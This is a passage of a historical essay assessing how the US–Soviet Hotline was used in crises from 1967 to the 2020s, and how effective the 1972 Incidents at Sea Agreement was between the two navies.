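On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. The commander of the American Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean did not know who was responsible, but ordered two carriers to send eight armed attack aircraft with fighter cover at about 9:45 a.m. He authorised the pilots to destroy attackers if necessary to protect the ship. Soviet ships watching the carriers would see American warplanes heading towards Egypt, two days after Egypt had accused the same carriers of bombing it.

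At 10:15 a State Department official, Foy Kohler, telephoned the Soviet chargé in Washington to say that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Half an hour later the Pentagon received Israel's admission that it had attacked the ship by mistake. At 11:00 Johnson approved a hotline message, which left at 11:17 and reached Moscow at 11:24. In it he told Kosygin what had happened, gave the same explanation for the flight and asked him to inform the "proper parties". At 12:20 Kosygin replied that he had passed the information to Nasser.

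This is the strongest evidence in the correspondence that the Hotline helped. Johnson was explaining a specific military movement that Moscow could easily have misread, and Kosygin took the message seriously enough to relay it. Simon and Simon report that Kosygin first learned of the incident from the Hotline, even though Kohler had used the ordinary route an hour earlier by telephoning the chargé. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow said the link existed partly "to avoid misinterpretation of military moves and incidents during an intense crisis". Thompson thought the notice made a big impression on the Russians.

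The fleet's messages, which Jewish Virtual Library also reproduces, make the episode less impressive. The fleet commander had ordered "Recall all strikes" at 10:40, 37 minutes before Johnson's message left Washington. Kosygin therefore read about a mission the Americans had already called off, and the warning might well have come too late to prevent any Soviet reaction to the outbound aircraft. The flight was also not only for investigation, since the pilots had orders to defend the ship, and Moscow could have discovered this if the aircraft had met an attacker.

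No published document shows that Soviet leaders had noticed the aircraft or were considering a response. The hotline message reduced the chance of a misunderstanding, but there is no evidence that it stopped one from leading to war. Kosygin would also have received the chargé's report in time, though perhaps an hour or more later.

A communication failure within the American armed forces helped put the *Liberty* in danger. Nearly eleven hours before the attack, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the ship to stay 100 miles from the coasts of the countries at war, but she never received the order. A faster link between Washington and Moscow could not have fixed that, just as it could not have reached the Soviet submarines in October 1962.

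### 10 June: the ultimatum

Neither side used the line on 9 June, when Israel began a ground offensive against Syria. The next morning the Soviet Union broke off relations with Israel, and about two hours later Kosygin sent Johnson an ultimatum. If the fighting did not stop "in the next few hours", he wrote, Moscow would make "an independent decision", which might bring the superpowers into a clash and lead to "a grave catastrophe". He proposed that Johnson demand an Israeli ceasefire, said the Soviet Union would warn Israel of "necessary actions", including military ones, and asked for Johnson's views.

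| Sent | From | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | Kosygin | Threatens independent action, including military action |
| 9:39 a.m. | Johnson | Reports Israeli assurances of a ceasefire and asks Moscow to appeal to Syria |
| 9:44 a.m. | Kosygin | Disputes the assurances and says Israel is advancing towards Damascus |
| 10:58 a.m. | Johnson | Says Israel denies this, and asks whether Moscow has pressed Syria |
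| 11:31 a.m. | Kosygin | Confirms contact with Damascus and reports continued fighting near Kuneitra |
| 11:58 a.m. | Johnson | Says military action appears to be ending |

Johnson and Kosygin exchanged the six messages over three hours and ten minutes, according to the times in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. Kosygin sent his second message only five minutes after Johnson sent his first reply, although Kosygin said he had read it. The Hotline's planners had chosen text partly to give leaders time to reflect, but the two men were now writing almost as quickly as they could have talked.

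In the White House, Thompson checked the Russian original to make sure that Kosygin had written "including military". Johnson's advisers debated whether Moscow meant to intervene or was testing them, and some worried that too polite an answer would look like backing down. Johnson still replied calmly and made no threat of his own. Simon and Simon credit the peaceful outcome mostly to the level-headed American reaction.

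Johnson and Kosygin could not establish over the hotline what was happening in Syria. Kosygin said that he had uninterrupted contact with Damascus and that the Israelis were still attacking. Johnson passed on Israeli assurances to the contrary, but Thompson recalled that the officials with him thought Kosygin was probably right. The United States no longer had an embassy in Damascus, so Richard Helms, the CIA director, tried to get information through friendly governments that did. The Americans finally learned from television coverage of the Security Council that Israel had accepted whatever ceasefire arrangements the UN's representative proposed. Johnson included this in his next message, and the tension began to ease.

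It is harder to say whether the ultimatum helped to stop the Israelis. It did lead the Americans to press them harder. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach left the meeting to see the Israeli ambassador and warned him that if Israel's assurances were wrong, "our credibility with the Russians would suffer". But Rusk had sent Israel an urgent demand for a ceasefire the night before. The American ambassador in Tel Aviv reported that the Israelis had decided to stop before he received the account of Katzenbach's warning. He attributed their decision to American anxiety, Israel's worsening position in the Security Council and the risk of overextending itself in Syria. He thought the Soviet break in relations had worried the Israelis less than it should have.

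### The Sixth Fleet and McNamara's account

While the leaders exchanged messages, the Americans also signalled to Moscow by moving the Sixth Fleet, as Helms described in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. McNamara suggested turning the fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, and Helms said that Soviet submarines following the ships would report the change to Moscow at once. Johnson agreed, and McNamara gave the order by telephone. Moving a fleet is a stronger signal than a teleprinter message, so Johnson could keep his written replies mild while showing that he might fight.

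McNamara later said the fleet turned back to defend Israel against a possible Soviet attack, not to support Israel's attack on Syria. He expected the Soviet Union to begin with air power, which American aircraft would then have had to oppose. The written order was more restrained. It described the movement as precautionary, set a moderate speed and kept the ships out of the waters nearest the fighting.

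Some historians think the Sixth Fleet's movement made Moscow back down. Simon and Simon disagree, because the operational orders went out too late. The surviving telegram is timed 11:22 a.m., nine minutes before Kosygin's last and milder message, and after Israel had announced that it considered the ceasefire in effect. McNamara's telephone call came earlier, but the memorandum does not give its time, so the fleet may have turned before the telegram was sent.

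McNamara also made the ultimatum sound blunter than it was. In another interview in the National Security Archive, he quoted Kosygin as writing, "If you want war, you'll get war." No such sentence appears in Kosygin's message, and McNamara admitted that Kosygin "didn't actually use those words" in the interview where he described the fleet's movement.

### How the line's speed affected the danger

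The ultimatum was the one occasion in June 1967 when the Hotline's speed may have mattered a great deal. Kosygin had set a deadline of a few hours, and Johnson answered in 51 minutes. An exchange through the embassies might have taken most of the time available. But a leader who expects an answer within the hour can set a shorter deadline, as governments with telegraphs did in July 1914. The threat also did not depend on the Hotline, since Shevchenko warned an American diplomat in New York that morning that the situation could lead to military measures and a superpower confrontation.

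The hotline exchange also moved faster than other sources of information. Soviet officials had told Boris Sedov, a KGB officer in Washington, to sound out the American official Raymond Garthoff about how the United States would respond to Soviet intervention. The two men met for lunch, but only after the leaders had exchanged the important messages. Simon and Simon argue that if the leaders' exchange had gone badly, Moscow would have had to decide without this evidence of American resolve.

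### Soviet intentions and Johnson's claim

Two weeks after the war, Johnson and Kosygin met in Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson praised Kosygin for starting the Hotline exchange and said that they had "managed to alleviate the situation". Simon and Simon only partly agree. They found that the line carried useful information, especially about the *Liberty*, but that Moscow also used it to bargain, assign blame, play for time and threaten force.

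Any judgment of the hotline's role depends partly on what the Soviet government wanted. Traditional accounts hold that it wanted to prevent a war, or at least end one quickly, and blundered along the way, which would make Kosygin's first message a sincere if vague appeal for peace. At the other extreme, Ginor and Remez (2011), in *Too Little, Too Late*, argue that Moscow deliberately provoked Israel into striking first to give Soviet forces an excuse to intervene. If so, the message was a diversion, and Johnson's friendly answer shows how easily a crisis channel can be used to deceive.

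Simon and Simon lean towards the second reading of that message. Kosygin had inspected the Hotline equipment before the war and said that he might need it soon. His message also mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Jordan and Syria had joined the fighting hours earlier, which suggests that someone drafted it in advance. The omission is weak evidence, because Rusk's 5:25 a.m. telegram also mentioned only Israeli and Egyptian forces, nearly two hours after the king of Jordan had told foreign ambassadors that his country was at war. Simon and Simon acknowledge that Moscow may not have known how far the fighting had spread.

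The ultimatum was dangerous whatever Kosygin intended. If he was bluffing, Johnson might have believed him and prepared for war. If he meant it, the Hotline gave Johnson a warning and a chance to reply, but did nothing to stop Israel's advance, which had prompted the threat. Simon and Simon therefore recommend studying the consequences of Soviet behaviour instead of trying to establish whether Kosygin was bluffing, which cannot be determined from the available archives.

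At Glassboro, Johnson also proposed yearly summits. Kosygin declined, saying that Johnson could use the Hotline whenever he wanted to talk. In June 1967 Kosygin seems to have regarded the line as one diplomatic channel among several, though Simon and Simon later argued that leaders could use it as a symbol of trust in a crisis.

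## US–Soviet and US–Russian lines after 1967

Nobody outside the two governments knows exactly how often their leaders used the Hotline after June 1967. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), a secret paper for the president's national security adviser, described use of the line since 1967 as infrequent. By then, presidents had chosen to release information only about the 1967 exchanges. Memoirs and declassified files have since provided some of the missing information.

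| Date | Occasion | Purpose | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1971 | India–Pakistan war | The White House put pressure on Moscow | The war ended within days, though the message's part in that is uncertain |
| October 1973 | Arab–Israeli war | Both leaders tried to make a ceasefire hold | Fighting went on for about three days after the first message |
| March 1977 | Arms-control talks | Carter tried to advance the SALT II negotiations | Moscow rejected his proposals that month |
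| December 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Carter protested | Soviet troops stayed until 1989 |

The 1971 and 1979 messages appear in Miller, and the other two episodes in Simon and Simon. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, recalled that he and an aide drafted the 1971 message "to keep up the pressure". Jimmy Carter called his 1979 message on Afghanistan the toughest of his presidency. In both messages, the White House was objecting to Soviet policies that it thought it understood well, not trying to clear up a misunderstanding.

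Popular histories also list hotline messages about Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. Barack Obama's 2016 warning to Vladimir Putin about election interference went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, although newspapers reported it as a hotline message.

### The 1973 Arab–Israeli war

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Washington and Moscow again armed opposite sides, but Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, knew each other much better than Johnson and Kosygin had. They had met at two summits and exchanged 55 messages before the war. Many of these messages passed between Anatoly Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador, and Kissinger, who had become secretary of state.

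Nixon and Brezhnev sent each other 30 messages in October 1973. Simon and Simon found that only eight went by Hotline, while the other 22 went through diplomatic channels. Just before the war, Kissinger learned that an Arab attack was imminent and suggested that Dobrynin contact Moscow over the Hotline. Dobrynin thought the line was for leaders only, so he telephoned through the White House switchboard instead.

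| Washington time | Route | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October, 12:36 p.m. | Hotline | Brezhnev protests that Israel has broken the ceasefire |
| 23 October, 1:10 p.m. | Hotline | Nixon blames Egypt but promises to insist that Israel comply |
| 24 October, 10:00 p.m. | Dobrynin | Brezhnev proposes a joint force and says Moscow may otherwise act alone |
| Night of 24–25 October | Military alert | American forces go to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness |
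| 25 October, early morning | Diplomatic channel | Nixon replies to Brezhnev's letter |
| 26 October, late evening | Hotline | Brezhnev objects to the alert and asks for joint action |
| 27 October, 1:00 a.m. | Hotline | Nixon promises to ask Israel to let supplies through |
| 27 October, about 8:00 a.m. | Hotline | Nixon reports that Israel has let a convoy through |

Kissinger and Brezhnev agreed on a ceasefire in Moscow on 21 October, but Israel went on fighting and trapped Egypt's Third Army east of the Suez Canal. In *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), Brezhnev complained over the Hotline, and Nixon answered 34 minutes after the first copy arrived. The same day, the United States agreed to a second Security Council resolution. This seems to have satisfied Brezhnev until he saw that the Israelis were still fighting.

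A faster answer would not have helped, because Nixon was promising a ceasefire that his own government had undermined. On his way home from Moscow, Kissinger had stopped in Israel and given what the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, calls a "virtual green light" for ceasefire violations. On 24 October Nixon assured Brezhnev that Israel had stopped fighting, but it had not.

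The most dangerous message of the 1973 crisis was sent outside the Hotline. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev (1973) called for American and Soviet troops to enforce the ceasefire together, raised the possibility of the Soviet Union acting alone, and asked for an "immediate and clear reply". Kissinger later described the letter as one of the most serious challenges a Soviet leader had ever made to an American president. Officials in Washington had two quick ways to ask Brezhnev what he meant by acting alone, but they used neither. They put American forces on alert before they answered, and Brezhnev waited eight hours for the reply.

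Moscow did not send troops, and under American pressure Israel stopped fighting by 26 October. One explanation is that the alert, as a costly signal, frightened the Soviet leaders into backing down. Simon and Simon, drawing on the memoirs of Dobrynin and another Soviet diplomat, argue that Brezhnev had expected Nixon to read the letter as a plea for help, not a threat. Radchenko (2018), in *Brezhnev and Nixon*, also attributes the scare to bad crisis management, not Soviet aggression. If they are right, the Americans may have deterred an intervention that Moscow had not decided on. But Brezhnev had raised the possibility of sending troops alone, so Kissinger's alarm was understandable.

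Simon and Simon think that Nixon, who trusted Brezhnev, would have read the letter more calmly than Kissinger did, though this is impossible to test. Nixon was preoccupied with the Watergate scandal and left much of the crisis to Kissinger, so Brezhnev could not be sure who was really answering him, which is a weakness of any leader-to-leader line.

Brezhnev used the Hotline again late on 26 October, after Nixon had described the letter of the 24th at a press conference. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon promised to raise the question of food, medicine and blood for the trapped Egyptians, and seven hours later he reported a result. The exchange was useful, but the fighting was nearly over and Dobrynin could have delivered the same messages at least as quickly. It also did little to restore trust. On 28 October Brezhnev wrote of a "crisis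 of confidence", and in November Nixon apologised to him through Dobrynin.

### False alarms and the war scare of 1983

The Hotline's founders worried most about accidents, and by the late 1970s the two governments had a procedure for reporting them. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents and other incidents that might look like an attack. A protocol of September 1976, in force from March 1977, gave them six coded messages for these notifications, each made up of a code word and a number. Both governments held the full text that each code stood for, so nobody had to draft anything in an emergency.

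| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accident or unexplained incident may have involved a nuclear detonation |
| ATOM 222 | Our missile warning systems have detected unidentified objects |
| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with our warning or communication systems |
| ATOM 444 | A missile of ours without a nuclear warhead has gone astray |
| ATOM 555 | We have detected an unexplained nuclear incident: please explain your actions |
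| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred: please do not misread our actions |

A government that received ATOM 222, 333 or 555 had to urgently send any relevant information it had. The protocol may have stayed entirely secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

Two false alarms soon gave the Americans a reason to use it. On 3 October 1979 a warning system reported a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. On 9 November software for simulating a Soviet attack somehow fed its data into the live displays at the North American air defence command. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone at 3 a.m. that 250 missiles were coming, and then that there were 2,200. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems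 showed nothing.

A query to Moscow could hardly have helped Brzezinski, who believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The Pentagon estimated that a short emergency message could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval, and that translating an incoming Soviet message took about ten minutes. The codes would have saved some of that time, but the reply would have been worth little, because the Soviet government would have denied an attack whether or not it had just launched 2,200 missiles. The Americans could get quicker and more believable evidence from their own satellites and radars.

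The Hotline could have been more useful for reassuring Moscow. During the November alarm, ten American fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war. Soviet forces might have noticed and wondered why, a situation close to the one ATOM 666 covered. But the documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) contain no Hotline message from either side. Brezhnev complained five days later, through Dobrynin, that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials argued over the tone of their answer until 4 December, when they delivered one calling his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

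A faulty computer chip caused further false alarms on 3 and 6 June 1980, and bomber crews started their engines. The Soviet government again raised the matter afterwards through its diplomats. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, and an official would not rule it out. That September, a missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas. According to *Close Calls* (Taylor and Bean, 2022), people still disagree about whether the United States should have reported the accident over the Hotline.

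The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its satellites appeared to detect several American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, saw no visual confirmation of a launch and reported that the alarm was false. Taylor and Bean note that the Soviet military did not use the Hotline to check. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the danger is "somewhat exaggerated" in the popular account, which credits Petrov's judgement with preventing a nuclear war. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation. In response to the alarm alone, the leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which opens the circuits for a launch order but does not launch anything. Because they had time to wait, they had little reason to ask the United States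 over the Hotline. Podvig's evidence comes mostly from memoirs and interviews, since hardly any documents on Soviet accidents are available.

Six weeks later NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some Soviet leaders and officers feared, to varying degrees, that the West would use such an exercise as cover for a first strike. In June the general secretary, Yuri Andropov, had warned a visiting American envoy, Averell Harriman, in person about war through "miscalculation" (National Security Archive, 2013). No known document records a Hotline message about the exercise. American officials did not recognise how deep the Soviet fear was, so they could not calm it. If Moscow had asked, they would have said it was only an exercise whether or not an attack was coming.

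The available evidence suggests that neither government used the Hotline for the accidents and scares it was meant to handle, though secret messages may still come to light. During the alarms, it was too slow and its answers were too easy to fake. Afterwards, when an explanation might have helped, neither side thought the matter was urgent enough to use it.

### Speed or symbol?

Simon and Simon point out that on all but one of the occasions when leaders used the Hotline, they had a faster diplomatic channel available. This challenges the usual view that the Hotline's speed is what prevents miscalculation. Their claim relies partly on Kissinger's memoirs, and the Pentagon contradicted it in its 1977 paper, describing the Hotline as the most rapid and direct link in an emergency. The Pentagon ran the Hotline and Kissinger ran the channel through Dobrynin, so each had a motive to praise its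 own. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because a few minutes either way were trivial compared with the eight hours Brezhnev waited in October 1973.

Simon and Simon argue that leaders wanted a way to be believed. Khrushchev had used ordinary channels in 1962 to deny that he was putting missiles in Cuba, which made honest messages sent through them hard to believe. The Hotline gave later leaders a new channel that both sides associated with avoiding nuclear war. In their account, leaders use it to establish temporary trust when they don't trust each other personally or are losing that trust.

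The timing in 1973 partly fits the theory. Brezhnev wrote to Nixon through ordinary channels for the first 17 days of the war, while he still trusted Nixon. He turned to the Hotline when the ceasefire broke down, and again after the alert and the press conference. But he sent the letter of 24 October through Dobrynin, even though he was openly questioning Nixon's honesty and badly needed Nixon to believe him. Simon and Simon argue that he still had enough trust in Nixon to use the ordinary channel. That may be so, but then the theory could explain the use of either channel.

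Miller regards the Hotline as only a conduit that leaders can use to calm a crisis or inflame it. Kosygin's ultimatum in 1967, Kissinger's pressure in 1971 and Carter's protest over Afghanistan all support this view. Simon and Simon could answer that the invasion of Afghanistan was not a crisis in their sense, and they accept that trust created by the line soon disappears when a leader's words and deeds diverge. Even so, a leader who knows that the line also carries threats cannot infer goodwill from its use. Trust is also hard to distinguish from ordinary politeness in the messages, and both crises that Simon and Simon studied ended well.

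A weaker version of the symbolic argument, that choosing the Hotline adds urgency or emphasis to a message, is more convincing. Earlier scholars cited by Simon and Simon thought this, and the Pentagon paper supports it with a report from experience that a Hotline message gets the Soviet general secretary's immediate attention. That attention is as useful to a leader making a threat as to one explaining an accident.

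### Upgrades, and whether the line would survive a war

The two governments have modernised the Hotline three times. In 1971 they agreed to add satellite circuits, which entered service in January 1978. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which replaced the teleprinters by 1986. Since January 2008 the line has been a dedicated computer network, on which operators coordinate by chat and send formal messages by e-mail.

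No known crisis turned out differently because of any of these changes. The 1973 messages went over the original type of link. Carter's protest over Afghanistan is the only well-documented use in a crisis since the satellites came into service, and better equipment would not have made Brezhnev withdraw. The fax machines could transmit maps, but there is no public record of a leader sending one in an emergency. However, the governments wanted the satellites mainly for reliability, as FAS explains, and evidence of prevented breakdowns is hard to find. The coded messages of 1976 shortened the end-to-end delay more, at least in theory, because they removed most of the drafting and translation.

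Schelling had hoped that enemies could use such a line to limit a nuclear war or end one. In 1983 a group at Harvard warned that the Hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". Desmond Ball, an Australian expert on nuclear command systems, went further in 1991, writing in a passage that Miller quotes that the Hotline "is not designed to survive or function in a war environment". In 1977 it was vulnerable because its American terminals were in the Pentagon, the White House and a reserve command post in Maryland, all obvious targets, and its cables ran through London and Rome.

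Ball's criticism applies only once a war has started. As Taylor and Bean point out, it means that the Hotline would probably fail at two of its three official jobs, controlling escalation and ending a war, neither of which it has ever had to do. Several research institutes have since begun work on CATALINK, a proposed hotline system that would use open-source digital technology and could connect more than two states.

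### Military lines over Syria and Ukraine

When Russia began bombing in Syria in September 2015, an American-led coalition was already flying there against the Islamic State group. The next month the American and Russian defence ministries agreed on rules to keep their aircraft apart, and their officers began to telephone each other about planned operations. Shortly before the Americans struck a Syrian airbase in April 2017, they used this contact to warn Russian forces. Russia announced in protest that it was suspending the arrangement, but the two sides later resumed it.

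On the night of 7 February 2018 several hundred fighters attacked a post near Khasham, in eastern Syria, where American special forces were working with Kurdish-led allies. Many of the attackers were Russians employed by Wagner, a private military company. American officers had seen the force gathering and spoke to their Russian counterparts before, during and after the attack. The Russian officers told them that the fighters were not theirs. James Mattis, the American defense secretary, later told senators that after this assurance he ordered the attacking force destroyed. American aircraft and artillery killed many of the attackers, perhaps a hundred or more. The Russian foreign ministry eventually acknowledged several dozen dead and wounded from Russia and neighbouring countries.

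The line worked at Khasham in that the Americans got an answer and acted on what they heard. It could not prevent the battle, because the officers who answered either did not control the attackers or would not admit that they did. Their denial may still have kept the clash from growing. Once Moscow had disowned the fighters, the Americans could strike them without attacking the Russian armed forces, and the Russian government did not have to respond.

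In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Pentagon opened a similar line to the Russian defence ministry. In November 2022 an American official said the two sides had used it once, when the Americans raised concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure. The historian Bernd Greiner said in DW's *Ukraine war* (2023) that outsiders did not know whether the leaders had used the Hotline over Ukraine, and that regular contact between the armed forces had almost ceased. In November 2024 a Kremlin spokesman said the presidents' secure line was not in use.

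Contacts improved after Donald Trump returned to office. He and Putin spoke by telephone several times in 2025, and in February 2026 the American military command in Europe announced that the two countries would resume the high-level military dialogue they had suspended in late 2021. Little is publicly known about how often officers used the Ukraine line in 2025–26, or about what remains of the Syrian line since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

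## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union signed INCSEA, their agreement on conduct at sea, in Moscow on 25 May 1972. In 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called it "a quiet success for arms control" in the title of an article, and many officials and historians have agreed. If they are right, the agreement succeeded without relying on a fast line between the capitals.

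### Collisions and close passes

Through the 1950s, most clashes between American and Soviet forces took place in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to detect radars, and more than 100 airmen died, according to McKinney's (2019) review of David Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*. Winkler, a former US Navy commander, is the leading historian of the agreement. In the 1960s, the clashes spread to the sea. The Soviet navy first sent spy ships disguised as trawlers to follow American carriers, then added warships once it had enough of them.

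A carrier usually has to hold a steady course into the wind while its aircraft take off and land, so a ship that cuts across its path can stop flights without firing. In May 1967 Soviet warships threatened to disrupt flights from the carrier *Hornet* in the Sea of Japan. The American destroyer *Walker* moved to keep them away, and they collided with it. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) dates the collision to 1968, but McKinney's summary of Winkler supports 1967.

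Pedrozo, a retired Navy captain who taught law at the US Naval War College, also describes a worse accident. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea. It crashed while attempting another, killing the whole crew. A government that knew only that its bomber had crashed beside an American carrier could easily have assumed the Americans had shot it down.

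Washington had already proposed talks that March, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Soviet leaders apparently feared that their young, inexperienced naval officers might rashly start a superpower showdown. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* reports that naval staffs negotiated in two nine-day sessions and kept the talks away from political attention. The main disagreement was that the Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the Americans wanted general standards of conduct. Richard Moss, a historian at the Naval War College, writes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the Soviet negotiators gave way on the understanding that they could raise the matter again. They did, and the two countries have never settled it.

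### Rules, signals and reports

| Element | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvring | Stay well clear of the other side's ships, do not hinder its formations, and watch it only from a safe distance | During an encounter |
| Simulated attacks | Do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships | During an encounter |
| Other harassment | Do not launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges | During an encounter |
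| Aircraft | Approach with caution, and do not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them | During an encounter |
| Signals | Use agreed signals to show operations and intentions | During an encounter |
| Advance warning | Announce dangerous activities, as a rule three to five days ahead | Before an activity |
| Incident reports | Tell the other navy about collisions and other incidents through its naval attaché | Afterwards, with no deadline |
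| Review | Meet at least once a year to discuss how the agreement is working | Yearly |

*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) contains the wording of these provisions. Most of them regulate what crews do when they meet. A captain who follows them can avoid an incident without contacting anyone on shore.

The signals are the quickest form of communication in the agreement. During its first year, the two navies developed a special set so that captains with no common language could tell each other what they were about to do. The signals are also fairly easy to believe, because a captain who signals a turn to port and then turns to starboard puts his own ship at risk. He has little reason to lie as long as he wants to avoid a collision.

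Incident reports travel much more slowly than messages did on the Hotline, which carried them between the capitals in minutes in June 1967. The US Navy informs the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, the Soviet navy informs the American attaché in Moscow, and each attaché then has to pass the report home. But the attaché route has the advantage of connecting the people who command the ships. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes the agreement's success partly to having naval officers, not career diplomats, manage it.

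The first annual review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his officers to take no interest in secrets and to admit that the Russians might be right. An airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel answered that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev calmly ordered breakfast, and for the rest of the visit he told people how honest Weinel was. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes the incident as the start of a good working relationship. On 22 May the two governments signed a protocol promising not to simulate attacks on each other's non-military ships.

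### How many incidents there were

Writers on the agreement often state that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40. Pedrozo says this happened within two years of the agreement's entry into force. His footnote cites a 2009 article about confrontations in the South China Sea by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral. Pedrozo does not say who counted the incidents, how they defined one or how they treated minor cases. Without those details, nobody can check the figures or compare them with later years.

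Winkler's book, which covers 1945 to 2016, lists some 250 adversarial encounters, according to another review of the book, Bogart's *Incidents at Sea*. At the late 1960s rate of 100 incidents a year, it would have taken two and a half years to reach that total. The two counts must therefore use very different definitions, and combining them would be a mistake.

Other sources report a decline in incidents but do not quantify it. John Lehman, the secretary of the Navy, said in 1985 that incidents had become much rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. John Warner, who had negotiated and signed the agreement for the United States, wrote that it had greatly reduced incidents. Winkler thinks they dropped substantially in the first decade, and McKinney reports from Winkler's book that they also became less severe. All of these judgements are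 American, two are by men with a stake in the agreement's reputation, and McKinney criticises Winkler for using virtually no Russian sources. The agreement among these accounts makes a decline likely, but its size is unknown.

### Other possible reasons for a decline

The agreement came into force during détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers in the early 1970s, when both governments had reasons to restrain their navies anyway. That could explain a drop in incidents in the first few years, but not why Lehman still saw fewer incidents in the mid-1980s, after détente had collapsed.

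Incidents may also have fallen because the two navies met less often. Moss, following Winkler, blames the incidents of the 1960s partly on the Vietnam War, which brought American and Soviet ships close together. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, just when the incident count is supposed to have fallen. The Soviet navy later kept more of its effort near home to protect its missile submarines. As a hypothetical example, if the two navies met 1,000 times in one year and had 100 incidents, then met 500 times in another year and had 40, incidents would have fallen by 60 per cent, but the risk per encounter only from 10 to 8 per cent. No public source gives the number of encounters, but at least in the Mediterranean they probably did not become rarer, because the Soviet squadron there remained large.

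Soviet officers also gained experience. If Moscow was right to worry about rash young captains in 1970, those captains would have become steadier over the next ten years even without the agreement. The agreement's annual reviews may have helped teach them, so its effect is hard to separate from that of experience.

Changes in reporting could have raised or lowered the number of recorded incidents. Before 1972 each side accused the other in newspapers. Afterwards the navies handled complaints privately, so the public heard about fewer incidents even if just as many occurred. But the agreement also gave captains a reason to write down every violation, which would tend to raise the navies' own counts.

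### The Mediterranean in October 1973

The 1973 Arab–Israeli war tested the agreement 17 months after it was signed. According to *A Tale of Two Fleets* (Goldstein and Zhukov, 2004), the Soviet squadron in the Mediterranean had 52 ships just before the fighting began, and the Americans had 48 warships there two days later. Both fleets grew quickly. Rabinovich, a journalist and historian, puts the total at more than 150 vessels, including three carrier task forces and more than 30 submarines. Soviet ships followed the American carriers closely, but the two navies had no serious incident, which Pedrozo credits partly to the agreement.

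Goldstein and Zhukov use the journal of a senior Soviet staff officer, Yevgenii Semenov, to show how dangerous the situation still was. Soviet commanders expected American aircraft to destroy their ships, so they planned to fire first. "We are kamikazes," Semenov wrote after a briefing that January. On 26 October, the day after the fighting on land stopped, the squadron began intense exercises in attacking carriers, using the American task groups as targets. Such exercises are hard to reconcile with a ban on simulated attacks, although crews can rehearse much of an attack without visibly aiming anything. A Soviet missile ship could be ready to sink a carrier while keeping a safe distance and signalling every turn correctly.

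An earlier crisis weakens the case that INCSEA kept the two fleets calm in October 1973. In September 1970, when Syria sent forces into Jordan, up to 60 Soviet ships faced the American fleet in the Mediterranean. Soviet crews ran missiles onto their launchers in plain view and tracked American aircraft with fire-control radar. Goldstein and Zhukov mention no collision in that crisis either, though INCSEA did not yet exist. In 1973 the American government also ordered its carriers to stay in a defined area south of Crete. This made them easier to target, but it may have made accidents less likely, because Soviet captains knew where to find them. The agreement may well have improved behaviour at close quarters, but neither fleet's restraint in October 1973 depended on it alone.

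### The reviews of the early 1980s

In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American landing ship *Harlan County* went to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The US Navy counted six Soviet violations involving the ship between 11 and 18 April. Officials in Washington protested to the Soviet attaché, but two more incidents followed on 20 and 26 April. The head of the US Navy then considered postponing the annual review, due to open in Moscow on 12 May.

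A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, persuaded his colleagues to go ahead with the review. He argued that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach of the agreement, and that the review existed to deal with complaints like these. Winkler reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the Americans attended but declined the usual lavish outings. Their hosts kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

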